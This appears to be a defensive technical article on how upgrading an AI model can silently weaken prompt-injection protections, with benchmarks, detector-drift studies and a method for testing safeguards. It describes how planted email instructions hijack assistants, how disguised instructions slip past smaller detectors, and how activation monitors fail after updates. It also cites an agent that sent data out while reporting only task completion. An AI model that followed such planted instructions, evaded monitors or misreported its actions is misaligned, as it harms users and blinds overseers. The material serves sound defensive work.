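The OpenAI figures, which TechRepublic reports from an update of 3 August, are averages over attempts. The Gray Swan figures, which Anthropic published on 24 July, count an attacker as successful if any of fifteen attempts works. These two methods can rank models differently even when the underlying results are the same. If Sol failed often in a few scenarios and Luna failed occasionally in many, Sol could have the higher average failure rate, while an attacker making repeated attempts could succeed in more scenarios against Luna.

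But how attempts were counted probably doesn't explain this reversal. The formula for independent attempts gives an upper limit on the success rate over repeated attempts, so Luna's 43.9% implies a single-attempt rate of at least 3.8%. Sol's measured single-attempt rate on the same benchmark was 3.1%. Luna was probably less resistant than Sol on the first attempt too, so the difference must come mainly from the attacks or the test conditions.

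The two sets of tests used different attacks. People wrote Gray Swan's, and it chose ones that had worked against many models. OpenAI tested in its own environments, and its models had trained on attacks from GPT-Red. The smaller models may have learned those attacks as well as Sol did but resisted unfamiliar ones less well. That would explain the two rankings, but it is a guess. The gaps in OpenAI's results are also small, and chance is hard to rule out without knowing the number of attempts. Provider safeguards could also have affected Gray Swan's results, because it tested the models through their public service.

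Neither ranking is enough on its own for a customer choosing between the three for an email assistant. The Gray Swan result deserves more weight if the customer is worried about a new attack from a persistent outsider, because its attacks didn't come from the supplier.

### Scores that change when the model doesn't

The same model can score differently on different versions of a benchmark. On the Gray Swan benchmark, attackers given fifteen attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5 in the July card and 4.8% of the time in the Fable 5.1 card. Between the two cards, the benchmark grew from 28 scenarios to 37 and from 1,130 attacks to 1,804. Fable 5.1 scored 1.0% on the larger version. Comparing that with Opus 5's score in the July card would suggest that Fable 5.1 halved the success rate, but on the larger version the rate fell from 4.8% to 1.0%.

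The older coding attacker produced similarly puzzling results. Opus 5's rate rose from 0.56% to 2.68%, while Sonnet 5's stayed at 0.3%. The fallback had changed. For the later card, Anthropic required external testers to keep its blocking classifiers on, and Opus 4.8 answered 57% of the requests meant for Opus 5. None of Sonnet 5's requests went to another model, so the fallback didn't affect its rate.

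This also explains why Fable 5.1 looks like a step backwards in that test, with an attack success rate of 9.26%. That rate almost entirely measures Opus 4.8, which answered 95% of the requests sent to Fable 5.1, and 9.77% of the attempts it handled succeeded. Fable 5.1 answered only 369 requests itself, and no attack among them succeeded.

In the newer browser test of 110 scenarios, 29 of 1,100 injection attempts succeeded against Fable 5.1 with safeguards off. Opus 4.8 took over as the fallback in 11% of the attempts, and these accounted for 20 of the 29 successes. The success rate was about 17% when Opus 4.8 took over, compared with 0.9% when Fable 5.1 answered by itself.

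The commentary *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* concludes that the fallback is now the main weakness, and argues that customers should be able to turn it off or fall back to Opus 5, which it describes as a lot safer. The browser results support this, since only one of the 29 successes came through Opus 5. The coding results support it less, because Opus 5 did no better against the stronger attacker than Opus 4.8 seems to have done. Making the request fail instead of falling back would avoid the problem in both cases, but would leave work unfinished.

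The newer Fable 5.2 could do better on such tests even if the model itself were no more resistant to injection. Help Net Security reports that Fable 5.2 had about 60% fewer cybersecurity blocks and about 40% fewer biology blocks than Fable 5.1. If blocks fell as much in the browser test and nothing else changed, the attack success rate would drop from 2.64% to about 1.6% because Opus 4.8 would answer fewer requests.

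A supplier can also update a model without changing its name. OpenAI says in the GPT-5.2 system card that it compared the new models with the latest versions of the old ones, so the old models' scores may differ from those it published at launch. Scores from two system cards are comparable only if the date, exact model version, attack set, thinking setting and fallback all match.

### Why greater capability can help or hurt

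For an attack to succeed, the model has to accept the planted instruction and then manage to carry it out. As a rough formula:

success rate = chance of accepting × chance of completing

A more capable model can lower the first number. It may be better at tracking who asked for what, and at noticing that a request for a contract is out of place in an email about invoices. It can also follow a developer's warning more exactly.

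The share of accepted planted instructions that a model completes usually rises with capability, because a better model makes fewer of the mistakes that may have spoiled attacks in Red Hat's test. Suppose an old model accepts 20% of planted instructions and completes half of those, so 10% of attacks succeed. If a new model accepts only 15% but completes 95% of those, about 14% succeed. The company using the new model suffers more successful attacks even though the model has better judgement.

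Closer attention to instructions can also raise the first number, as Zang believes it did with GPT-4.1. OpenAI found a related problem in GPT-5.2 Thinking, in a test with no attacker. OpenAI asked the model about images it had removed from the prompt, and the model should have said that the image was missing. When the prompt required a specific format, such as a single whole number, GPT-5.2 made up an answer 88.8% of the time, compared with 34.3% for GPT-5.1. With looser requirements, the rate rose only to 54% for GPT-5.2. OpenAI's explanation was that the newer model prioritized following the instruction strictly. The same model scored 97.8% on the email attacks, so strict instruction-following doesn't have to weaken resistance to injection if training also teaches the model which instructions to ignore.

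This probably explains why the record is so uneven. In the 2023 BIPIA tests, when suppliers did little training against injection, more capable models tended to be more vulnerable on text tasks. Suppliers now train against it, and most new versions do better. But that training is separate from whatever makes a model better at coding or mathematics, so a supplier can give a cheaper model more of it or a more effective form. That would account for Sonnet 5 resisting injection better than Opus 5 in coding.

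## How can a model upgrade remove a protection nobody touched?

An upgrade can be as small as changing one model name in an application's settings, yet it can remove a protection in at least seven ways. Ordinary tests are likely to miss all of them because they check whether the assistant does its job, not whether an attacker can misuse it.

Those tests also tend to produce average scores. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) found that an update can raise average accuracy but make the model worse on individual cases. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) manually compared Claude versions on a small scale and found regressions that overall correctness scores didn't reveal. Neither paper measured prompt injection, but an average can hide those failures too. If 10 tests in 1,000 contain attacks, an assistant can fail all 10 and still pass 99% of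 its tests.

### 1. The safeguard never worked

Suppose the company wants its mail tool to send only to company addresses, but the code checks the main recipient and ignores anyone copied in. The old model almost never follows planted instructions, so the fault stays hidden. The team sends 200 hostile test messages, no contract is emailed outside the company, and the team concludes that the address rule prevented it.

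This rule passes every attack that uses the copy field, so the breach rate equals the model's follow rate. If the old model follows 0.2% of such instructions, the chance that 200 attempts produce no breach is 0.998^200, or about 67%. If the new model follows 5%, the same test should produce about ten breaches. Ordinary tests can't expose the fault with either model, because they send mail to permitted addresses, which a broken rule and a working one both accept.

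The closest documented case is the agent Zang described, which became less resistant to prompt injection after a move from GPT-4o to GPT-4.1. Fixing it took more than prompt changes, which suggests that the old model had been compensating for weak protection around it. Zang doesn't say whether an earlier safeguard had failed or the agent had none. The case supports the general idea that a resistant model can hide a gap in protection, but we can only infer that a broken safeguard could be hidden the same way.

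### 2. The new model reads the prompt differently, or the team shortens it

Prompt warnings and marking methods such as Spotlighting depend entirely on how the model responds to them. A new model receives the same warnings and marks but may give them less weight.

Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* gives an example of this kind of change. Fable 5.1 usually obeys a prompt line that tells it to answer directly without deliberating, but in Anthropic's testing, Fable 5.2 kept thinking at medium effort and above.

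*Prompt Migration* (2025) describes the same problem at Tursio, which makes search software for businesses. Tursio's prompts passed every test with GPT-4-32k, but only 98% with GPT-4.1 and 97.3% with GPT-4.5-preview. Tursio noticed the drop because it had a large test suite for the functions those prompts controlled. A warning about hostile email has no effect on most ordinary tasks, so a model can start to ignore it without failing any tests of those tasks.

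The team may also delete the warning. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5* says that skills (reusable sets of instructions) made for older models are "often too prescriptive" and can lower output quality. It suggests that developers "consider removing older instructions if default performance is better" and calls the new model's abilities a good reason to "re-evaluate which instructions, tools, and guardrails are still needed".

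Anthropic has followed this advice itself. The Decoder's *Anthropic says it cut 80 percent of Claude Code's system prompt* reports that a member of Anthropic's technical staff said the new class of models works better with a smaller prompt.

This advice is sensible for improving quality, but not for deciding whether to keep a security warning. The warning helps only during an attack, so a team that compares ordinary summaries with and without it will see no benefit, and may find that the assistant works slightly better without it. In Rahman and Kim's tests of GPT-4o, removing three words from a warning that had stopped every leak made it useless.

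Fable 5 may be less sensitive to wording than GPT-4o was. In its guide, Anthropic reports that a brief instruction now works as well as a long list for many behaviours, and tells developers to state clearly what the model should and shouldn't do. A short warning could therefore work as well as the long one it replaces. The advice to trim prompts and the effect of small wording changes are both documented, but the claim that trimming has led to a successful injection in a real application is an inference.

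### 3. The defence fits only the old model

Some defences, such as SecAlign, work because a developer has fitted them to one model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Hermon and colleagues also tested DefensiveTokens, a set of artificial tokens whose values a developer tunes for one model, and Qwen 2.5 7B had a security score of 96.9% with them. A company that replaces the protected model with a newer one has to fit the defence again.

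The unprotected replacement may even score better on ordinary tests. SecAlign makes a model drop some of the text it reads, so a team checking translations would find fewer missing sentences after switching to a model without it.

Detectors that read a model's internal activity have a similar weakness. *Attention is All You Need to Defend Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Zhong, Miao and colleagues, 2025) describes Rennervate, a detector that examines the assistant model's attention while it reads outside text. On the paper's main dataset, Rennervate classified between 97.88% and 99.58% of examples correctly, depending on which of five models it was reading. A new model can distribute its attention differently, so those figures can't be assumed to apply to it.

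Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, measured what happens to such detectors when the model changes. He trained simple classifiers, called probes, on two open models, then altered the models without changing the probes. His main measure was AUC, the chance that a probe scores a random positive example higher than a random negative one. He counted a fall of 0.05 or more as a big drop.

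| Change to the model | Share of tests with a big drop |
|---|---|
| Quantisation (storing the weights less precisely to save memory) | 1.9% |
| Fine-tuning with a small add-on (LoRA) | 43.3% |
| Fine-tuning on top of a quantised model (QLoRA) | 53.8% |

How often probes had a big drop also depended on what they were built to detect. Probes for personal data had one in 57.1% of tests, and probes for refusal in 7.9%. None was built to detect prompt injection, so the rate for injection detectors could be higher or lower. Duan repaired the damaged probes he tested by realigning the new model's activity with the old model's, which suggests that the information was still there in a slightly different form.

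*Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (Shire and Kim, 2026) showed that a detector can also fail while its AUC stays almost the same. Shire and Kim set each probe's threshold so that it flagged 1% of harmless prompts, then applied the same probe and threshold to an updated model. In the worst of 18 comparisons, the share of harmless prompts flagged rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. AUC changed by at most 0.0058 in the comparisons where the threshold failed, and all 18 probes would have met Duan's criteria.

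AUC doesn't reveal the problem because it depends only on the order of the scores. Suppose the scores of harmless prompts follow a bell curve, and those of harmful prompts follow the same curve three standard deviations higher. A threshold that flags 1% of harmless prompts then catches about 75% of harmful ones. If a new model lowers every score by one standard deviation, AUC stays at 0.983, but the old threshold catches only 37% of harmful prompts.

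In Shire and Kim's results, the threshold usually moved in the safer direction. The false alarm rate at least doubled in ten of the 18 comparisons and fell by half or more in one. But a detector that suddenly blocks one harmless message in seven is also a risk, because staff may switch it off.

Resetting the threshold using stored harmless prompts brought the false alarm rate back to its target in the first group of comparisons. But this repair needs a trustworthy set of prompts. When Shire and Kim replaced 10 prompts in a set of 1,000 with harmful ones, the reset probe caught at most 1.7% of harmful prompts.

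These probes were designed to detect harmful requests in general, so the evidence for injection detectors is again indirect. Developers can also design probes to carry over to an updated model. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) describes probes that use each prompt's position relative to fixed reference points, or anchors, instead of the model's raw activity. According to Shire and Kim, anchored probes of this kind reduce the change in AUC after an update. Even if the AUC is stable, developers still have to check the threshold.

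### 4. The new model understands what the detector can't

A detector has to read every message quickly and cheaply, so it often uses a smaller model than the assistant does. The software company Red Hat argues in *Beyond guardrails* (2026) that attackers can exploit this by hiding an instruction in a puzzle or a role-play that the main model can work out but the detector can't. A detector as capable as the main model would narrow the gap but would make every request slower and more expensive.

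An upgrade can remove a protection even when the detector stays the same. If neither the detector nor the old model can work out a hidden instruction, the detector misses the attack, but the attack fails because the model has nothing to follow. A newer model may understand the instruction and carry it out. The detector's score on the team's stored attacks stays the same, because neither has changed.

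Zhong and colleagues give some support to the idea that a detector depends on the ability of the model behind it. When they asked language models directly whether a text contained an injection, a GPT model missed 24% of injections and a DeepSeek model 36%. But they didn't test the same detector with a weaker and then a stronger assistant behind it, and Red Hat gives no figures for such a comparison, so this way of losing protection is inferred rather than measured.

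Better understanding may also help the new model recognise that the hidden text is an attack. The gap matters less for a detector that checks outgoing actions, because a request to send a contract to a stranger is the same however the attacker disguised the instruction.

### 5. The old model was too weak to finish the attack

An injected instruction might require an agent to complete many steps, such as finding a password, logging in to another system, locating a file there and copying it out. If an attack takes ten steps and the model succeeds at each one 80% of the time, it completes about 11% (0.8^10) of the attacks it attempts. A newer model that succeeds at each step 98% of the time completes about 82%. Successful attacks become almost eight times as common, even if both models attempt to follow injected instructions equally often.

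The lost protection is hard to notice because the team sees the same change as an improvement. Anthropic says Fable 5 works independently for longer than Opus 4.8, gets more reliable results on the first attempt and uses helper agents better. These advances help a user with a long task, but they would also help an attacker whose instruction the model had accepted.

Anthropic has deliberately used a weaker model as a protection. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Fable 5 hands certain requests about hacking, biology and other risky subjects to Opus 4.8, which lacks the reasoning ability to complete them. This shows how a model's limited ability can act as a protection, but it is little evidence about prompt injection because the arrangement is meant for users who ask for dangerous help. Lack of ability may also explain some of the failed attacks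 in Red Hat's test, but it is only an inference that those attacks would succeed after an upgrade.

The contract email hardly depends on this protection, because finding one file and sending it takes only two tool calls, and models have been able to do that for years.

### 6. Actions take a form that the check doesn't recognise

An application's checks expect tool calls and messages in a certain form. When a new model changes that form, a check may stop working or the team may have to rewrite it. The migration guide for Fable 5.2 documents several changes that could affect security, although it describes them as API changes.

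| Change in Fable 5.2 | Protection it could affect | How the protection could be lost |
|---|---|---|
| Forcing a tool call returns an error; Opus 5 and Fable 5 allowed it | The application makes the model call a screening tool before anything else | The developer asks for the call in the prompt, and the model sometimes skips it |
| Changing the tool list during a conversation and then sending back earlier thinking returns an error | The application withdraws the mail tool once the model has read outside email | The developer leaves the tool available and tells the model not to use it |
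| Strict tool formats aren't available to organisations that manage their own encryption keys; Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 support them | The format allows only listed recipients | The developer removes the format and doesn't add a check in code |
| A new set of computer-use tools replaces the old tool on most platforms | A check looks for the old tool by name | The new tools' actions don't match the name |
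| Text written between tool calls arrives in thinking blocks; with Opus 5 it arrived as ordinary text | A monitor reads this text for signs that an attacker has taken over | The monitor receives less text and raises no alarm |

Most of these changes cause an error, so a developer will notice them. The risk is that, for the changes in the first three rows, a quick fix can replace an enforced rule with an instruction in the prompt. Ordinary tests will still pass because the model usually follows that instruction.

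Anthropic offers safer replacements for some of them. It tells developers who lose strict formats to validate the model's output in their own code, and it provides a supported way to change tools mid-conversation. The text that moves into thinking blocks is more dangerous because the move causes no error.

The new features have risks too. Anthropic suggests that developers use system messages to give new instructions during a conversation. The model ranks these messages above the user's. A developer who copied part of an email into a system message would give any attacker's words in it the highest rank.

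An upgrade can also change the output format without changing the interface. In *Test Before You Deploy*, Opus 4.5 wrapped its answers in extra layers of data, and other versions returned empty results where an older one had produced output. A filter that looks for a recipient in one field could miss an address that the new model places elsewhere.

The interface changes are well documented. They could cause a loss of protection, but no source here reports an attack that succeeded for this reason.

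### 7. The supplier's default settings differ

A developer who leaves a setting blank gets the supplier's default, which can vary from model to model. For example, Zang writes that Google's newer stable Gemini models don't block harmful content unless the developer turns blocking on, while other Gemini models block content with a medium or high probability of harm.

Google's documentation confirms this account for the time when he wrote it, but the default has since changed again.

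| Version of Google's documentation | Default when the developer sets nothing |
|---|---|
| Google, 2024 | Block medium and high probability, in all categories |
| Google, late 2025 | Block nothing for newer stable models; block medium and high probability for the others, with exceptions for one category |
| Google's *Safety settings*, current | Filters off for Gemini 2.5 and later |

An application that never configured these filters would therefore have lost them when it moved from an early Gemini model to a current one. According to Google's *Safety and content filters*, "block nothing" still returns a harm score for each answer, which an application can use in its own checks, but "off" returns no scores. The same page says that the filters have no versions of their own, and that Google may change them for a future model but not for one it has already released.

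This route is well documented for content filters, but its effect on prompt injection is doubtful. Google's adjustable filters cover harassment, hate speech, sexual content, dangerous content and jailbreaks. None is designed to catch an email with instructions for an assistant to forward a contract. A filter might catch an injected message by accident if the message contained threats or resembled a jailbreak. Ordinary tests wouldn't show the loss of this protection, because normal business email rarely triggers these filters.

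Other defaults may matter more, such as the effort level, which is medium for Opus 5.5 and high for Fable 5.2. Anthropic warns that a request that doesn't set the effort level still succeeds after the switch, so the difference appears only in cost, speed and results. More thinking can raise or lower resistance to injection, so a different default can strengthen or weaken the protection.

### Model changes that nobody chose

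If a developer uses a model name such as "latest", the provider may point that name at a new model without the developer changing anything. Zang therefore advises developers to use a pinned version, which is a fixed, dated identifier.

Pinning a model version may not prevent every change. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) reports an experiment in which GPT-4o evaluated the work of an agent that adapted to its judgements. In May 2026, a measure of the evaluator's influence averaged 1.176 over eight runs. In June, the same experiment with the same dated model identifier gave exactly zero in all eight runs. The researchers conclude that a silent model update is the only plausible explanation. They checked that the procedure and the identifier were the same, but a fault in the test software could also produce eight exact zeros.

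*Test Before You Deploy* gives a weaker example. A database function passed every test with Claude Sonnet 4 one day and failed one test the next day, which the paper takes as a sign of a hidden infrastructure change. Models often give different answers to the same request, so a single failure is little evidence of such a change.

A pinned version also lasts only as long as the provider offers it. Providers retire old models, and sometimes a model disappears with almost no warning. thezvi wrote in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 three days after its release. Anthropic later restored access, according to its *Claude Fable 5.2* page. In the meantime, anyone with an application built on Fable 5 needed a different model and had little time to test it.

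A company's review process may miss changes like these because nobody at the company made them. *Recursive Governance* (2026) considers this problem for a monitor that compares an agent's reasoning with an approved baseline. After the provider releases a new model, the comparison can produce false alarms or false confidence. The paper proposes suspending the agent until the team has built and validated a new baseline. This policy is untested, and suspending an important assistant would be expensive.

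Some applications also save money by choosing a model for each request. Fable 5.2 costs twice as much per token as Opus 5.5, so a developer might keep it for difficult work and use Opus 5.5 for simple summaries. Protection then depends on which model reads the hostile email. Among OpenAI's models, for instance, GPT-5.6 Luna did much worse than GPT-5.6 Sol on the Gray Swan benchmark. If the software that chooses the model reads the email first, the sender can influence the choice.

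### Fable's fallback

Fallback can change the model in the middle of a conversation. Anthropic permits only two fallback models for Fable 5.2. Opus 4.8 takes over its blocked cybersecurity requests, and Opus 5 takes over its blocked biology requests.

According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, developers have to switch fallback on, or the application receives a refusal. Only a classifier's block triggers fallback; an overloaded server doesn't. The response names the model that answered. For about an hour, later requests in the same conversation usually go straight to the fallback model without trying Fable first. In Claude's own apps, fallback depends on a setting for automatic model switching.

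Developers can name up to three fallback models or accept Anthropic's recommendation for each subject. Anthropic can revise its recommendations, so if developers accept them, the fallback model could change without any change to the application's code.

Suppose the email assistant runs on Fable 5.2 with fallback on, and an employee receives a legitimate newsletter about software vulnerabilities. The classifier mistakes it for a hacking request, which Anthropic acknowledges can happen with harmless cybersecurity work. Opus 4.8 takes over and may still be reading her email when the message about the contract arrives half an hour later. In Anthropic's browser test, Opus 4.8 did worst of the four models with safeguards off.

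Any effect of Fable 5.2's fallback on prompt injection in such an application is inferred, because Anthropic designed the fallback for dangerous requests and its description of the mechanism includes no measurements of injection. The best supporting evidence is a browser test of the older Fable 5.1, in which most successful attacks came through Opus 4.8. With fallback off, the classifier can instead help by stopping a hostile message outright.

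### The email assistant before and after an upgrade

Suppose the company's assistant has four protections and no rule about recipients. When the company moves to a newer model, the team shortens the system prompt, as the supplier suggests. The new model doesn't accept forced tool calls, so the team uses the prompt to ask the model to make the screening call instead. The team doesn't intend any of these changes to weaken the protections.

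| Protection | Before the upgrade | After the upgrade |
|---|---|---|
| The model's training | The model rarely follows planted instructions | The model follows some that look like routine business requests |
| Warning in the prompt | It lists forbidden actions, including sending files outside | It asks the model to be careful with email |
| Small detector on incoming mail | It misses disguised instructions, which the model can't understand either | It misses the same instructions, but the model now understands them |
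| Screening tool | It checks every email | It checks an email when the model chooses to call it |

The team's ordinary tests improve. Summaries are more accurate, replies need fewer corrections, and the assistant finishes long tasks that it used to abandon.

As an invented example, suppose that attackers send the company 1,000 hostile emails in a year. Before the upgrade, the detector and the screening tool together miss 30% of them, and the model follows 1% of those that get through, so the company loses three contracts. After the upgrade, they miss 60% and the model follows 5%, so the company loses 30. Losses rise tenfold because the twofold increase in missed emails multiplies the fivefold increase in the rate at which the model follows them.

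If the mail tool had accepted only company addresses, it would have blocked all three requests before the upgrade and all 30 after it. That rule doesn't depend on the prompt, the screening call or the model's judgement, so upgrading the model wouldn't weaken it.

The mail tool's rule protects the contracts only if everything the assistant sends out goes through that tool. Suppose the team also gives the new model a computer-use tool so that the assistant can fill in online forms. The model can now open the company's webmail in a browser and send the contract from there, without the mail tool's rule being applied. If that happens with a tenth of the 30 instructions, three contracts leave the company, the same number as before the upgrade with no rule.

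The company could move the rule to its mail server, where it would cover both the mail tool and webmail. The company would still need a separate rule for file sharing, because a public link to the contract can give an outsider access without the company's server sending any email.

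## How can a team test which layer is protecting its application?

A team can test which layer is protecting its application by attacking a copy of it with the old model and then the new one, switching the safeguards on and off for each. It can then replace the model with a test program that always follows the attacker's instructions. The copy should run in a sandbox with dummy data, test accounts and a mail server that keeps every message instead of sending it, so that the attacks can do no harm even with every safeguard off.

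### Step 1: Define a breach as an event

For the email assistant, the team could put a random string in a dummy contract and set up a test mailbox outside the company's domain. A run counts as a breach if the contract arrives there. The model might send the contract in another encoding, which a search for the string would miss, so the team should also read anything else that arrives.

The model's own account of what it did isn't reliable. *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* (Shaw, 2026) ran 43 attacks on GPT-5.6 Terra with no safeguards, and one succeeded. In that case, the agent sent the data out and reported only that it had finished the user's task. A model mentioning the planted text also doesn't necessarily mean it was hijacked. *INFUSE* counts noticing or quoting an instruction as a breach only if the instruction also affects what the agent does.

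A test also needs to check what each tool call contained, not just which tool the agent used. Shaw audited a benchmark that counted an attack as successful whenever the agent used a tool the attacker wanted it to use, even if the user's task needed the same tool. An agent could ignore the attack, run the database query its user had asked for, and still count as hijacked. When Shaw rescored 258 attack runs by what each call contained, the attack success rate fell from 21.7% to 1.2%.

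A tool call can also look harmful but do nothing, for example if it filters records by a field that doesn't exist. *Lumen-bench* (2026), a benchmark for models that use tools, therefore runs the recorded calls in a sandbox to see what they change. But some harmful calls don't change any data. In *TACT-Bench* (2026), which tests whether customers can talk a shop's AI agent into breaking its rules, the agent can send a password-reset link to a stranger without changing the shop's database. The benchmark checks both the database and the list of calls.

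If a program counts the breaches, a person should check a sample of its decisions. In *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component*, Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar (2026) had two people label 200 attack runs by hand. Each person agreed with the program on at least 96% of the runs in each sample. Most disagreements were about reworded or clumsy attempts at the attacker's goal, which the program tended to miss.

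### Step 2: Record where each attack stopped

In the benchmark that Shaw audited, 39 of the 43 planted texts never reached the agent because of a fault in the test software, but the benchmark still counted them as attacks. Logging each run can prevent this and several similar mistakes.

| What to record | Mistake it prevents |
|---|---|
| The exact text that the model received | Counting an attack that never arrived as one that failed |
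| Every tool call the model wrote, with its arguments, before any check | Crediting the model for an attack that a safeguard stopped |
| The decision of each check | Crediting the wrong safeguard |
| Which model answered, and why it stopped | Mistaking a fallback, a provider's block or an exhausted budget for robustness |
| The final state of the sandbox and the test mailbox | Missing a breach that the agent didn't report |

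Shaw's test software won't start if it can't place the planted text, or if the task doesn't require the agent to read the file containing it. *TRAP* (2026), which tests agents by giving them old tool results in a new context, keeps a similar log. A separate program then reloads the saved state of the sandbox and checks it for errors. For live applications, Zang suggests logging which documents the model retrieved, which tool it called, the arguments with private data removed, and the result of the check.

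The log is most informative if detectors record their verdicts without blocking anything, because the team can then also see what the model does with the inputs they flag. *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) reports data of this kind from a public contest. Participants sent about 371,000 emails to an AI email assistant, trying to make it send a particular message to a particular address. The organisers recorded the model's tool calls even for emails that a detector had flagged.

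| | Emails not flagged | Emails flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Reached the assistant | 180,000 | 183,000 |
| Model called the mail tool | 7,200 | 34,000 |
| Call had the right address and content | 3,000 | 21,400 |

If the organisers had recorded only the successful attacks, they would have known only that 3,000 submissions, less than 1% of the total, succeeded. The full log shows that the model itself stopped most attacks, since it called the mail tool for only about 11% of the emails it received. The detectors flagged only half of all the emails, but 88% of those that produced a fully correct call. Attacks that worked on the model were easier to detect, perhaps because their instructions had to be plainer.

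These totals combine two models and five kinds of defence, including Spotlighting, which doesn't flag anything. A team testing its own application should keep a separate table for each combination of model and defence.

### Step 3: Run both models with the safeguards on and off

In the basic test, a team runs both the old model and the new one with all safeguards on and again with all of them off, using the same tasks and attacks in all four sets of runs. The runs with safeguards off measure how often each model follows a planted instruction, and the runs with safeguards on measure how often an attack gets through the whole application.

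If the new model follows far more injected instructions than the old one but the breach rate with safeguards on stays the same, the safeguards are now stopping attacks that the old model used to stop. If the breach rate rises too, the application was relying on the old model's resistance to injection.

The two models also need the same settings, or the test will measure several changes at once. Zang's checklist covers tool formats, how strictly the model must follow them, how different kinds of message are ranked, and the provider's safety settings. Thinking and fallback settings should match as well. If the team plans to shorten the system prompt during the upgrade, it needs to run the new model with the old prompt and again with the new one. Otherwise it can't tell whether the model or the edit caused a change.

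Developers usually can't switch off provider safeguards, so they should label these results as the model plus whatever its provider runs around it.

### Step 4: Switch the safeguards off one at a time

Comparing an application that has all its safeguards with one that has none doesn't show which safeguard matters. The organisers of the email contest had this problem in its second phase, when they introduced a new detector, revised prompts, a blocklist and several other changes at once. Attacks succeeded less often, but Abdelnabi and colleagues say they can't tell how much each change contributed.

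Switching off one safeguard at a time shows which attacks the others miss. But if two safeguards stop the same attacks, removing either one changes nothing, which can make a useful safeguard look worthless. The team should therefore also test each safeguard on its own. Some restrictions are easy to overlook. In Mikhalev's test, one restriction kept Granite 4.0 from writing outside addresses, so the tool server's rule had nothing to refuse from that model.

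Aljumaily and colleagues tested safeguards separately on two small open models, with 156 attack runs for each combination of safeguard and model. They recorded how often the model wrote the attacker's call and how often the attack then succeeded.

| Safeguard | Qwen2.5 1.5B: wrote the call | Qwen2.5 1.5B: attack succeeded | Qwen2.5 7B: wrote the call | Qwen2.5 7B: attack succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
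| None | 67% | 66% | 86% | 86% |
| Warning in the prompt | 65% | 65% | 55% | 55% |
| List of permitted tools | 63% | 42% | 88% | 67% |
| Rules tied to the user's task | 64% | 1.3% | 84% | 7.7% |

The warning can only work by changing what the model writes, so the two figures for each model are the same. The warning helped with the larger model but made no measurable difference with the smaller one. The task-specific rules hardly changed what either model wrote, but they stopped nearly all the attacks. The few attacks that got through made the agent include a false statement in a report it was allowed to write.

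### Step 5: Replace the model with an obedient stand-in

An obedient stand-in is a short program that replaces the model and always writes the attacker's tool call. In the email assistant, it would call the mail tool to send the dummy contract to the test mailbox. If the contract doesn't arrive, something other than the model stopped it.

The closest published test is in *Parallax* (Fokou, 2026). Fokou first tried the attacks on Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.1 8B. All three models refused every attack, with or without safeguards, so the results could not show whether the safeguards worked. Fokou then bypassed the model and fed 280 harmful tool calls directly to the safeguards. With the default settings, three calls (1.1%) got through. Stricter settings stopped all 280 but also blocked 18 of 50 legitimate actions.

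The 1.1% probably understates the share of new attacks that would get through. Fokou's first set of rules had gaps, such as unprotected password files, and he fixed them before reporting the final results. Detectors were also responsible for most of the 280 blocks, with 163 from a classification stage and 73 from a language model, compared with 43 from fixed rules. A different set of harmful calls could get past those detectors more often.

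A team can use an existing stand-in for the model. Pydantic's library for building agents includes a test model that calls every available tool by default. Temporal, which makes software for running long workflows, provides a fake model that returns scripted replies, including tool calls. Both are meant for testing ordinary software without paying for a real model. The scripted model is better for security tests because the team can script tool calls with the attacker's exact address and file.

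A team can also record the calls that a real model wrote during an attack and replay them through the safeguards. *Lumen-bench* does this with stored calls, without querying the model again. But a live agent may respond to a refusal by trying something else. In Mikhalev's test, Qwen3.5 tried again after every refusal, which a single recorded call wouldn't reproduce.

The stand-in can't test every safeguard:

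| Safeguard | Can the stand-in test it? |
|---|---|
| Rule on tools or recipients | Yes |
| Detector on outgoing calls | Yes, but only for the calls in the test |
| Detector on incoming text | Only with a version that waits for the planted text to arrive before it acts |
| Warning in the prompt, or Spotlighting | No |
| Detector that reads the model's internal activity | No, because there is no model to read |
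| Provider safeguards on the supplier's servers | No, because the test never contacts those servers |
| User approval | It can test whether the request appears, but not whether a person would notice the attack |

Warnings and Spotlighting work by steering the model away from writing the harmful call. The stand-in writes that call whatever the prompt contains, so a good warning and a useless one get the same result. Fokou left prompt warnings out of his main test for this reason. He also argues, correctly, that they provide no protection once an attacker controls the model, but this assumes the warning has already failed. A warning that prevents nine out of ten hijackings would still be useful, and only runs with a real model can measure how many it prevents.

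For an application that separates planning from reading, as CaMeL does, the team should use a stand-in only for the model that reads outside text. The design relies on the planner never seeing that text, so replacing the planner would test the application against a failure it isn't designed to withstand.

A stand-in can also make repeated requests, which matters when a person approves actions. Aljumaily and colleagues simulated a compromised model that kept asking a reviewer to approve harmful actions, with no enforced rules to back up the reviewer. The model got a severe action approved in every run. When the application allowed only one approval request per run, the model succeeded in 17.3% of runs. The researchers assumed how often the reviewer would make mistakes, so these figures don't predict how real staff would perform.

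### Step 6: Adapt the attacks and check ordinary work

The team should also use adaptive attacks, since fixed ones can make a defence look stronger than it is. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) assumes an attacker who knows the application's defences but can't change the model's weights or the code that enforces the rules.

The team should revise its attacks separately for each model and set of safeguards, with the same number of attempts each time. If it tunes the attacks only against the old model, the new one may look safer than it is. Too few attempts can also make a defence look safer than it is. Among the teams in the email contest that eventually succeeded, getting past a text classifier took an average of 89 submissions, and getting past a language model acting as a detector took 506. A few very persistent teams raised both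 averages, but a test that stopped after 20 attempts could easily have made both defences look secure.

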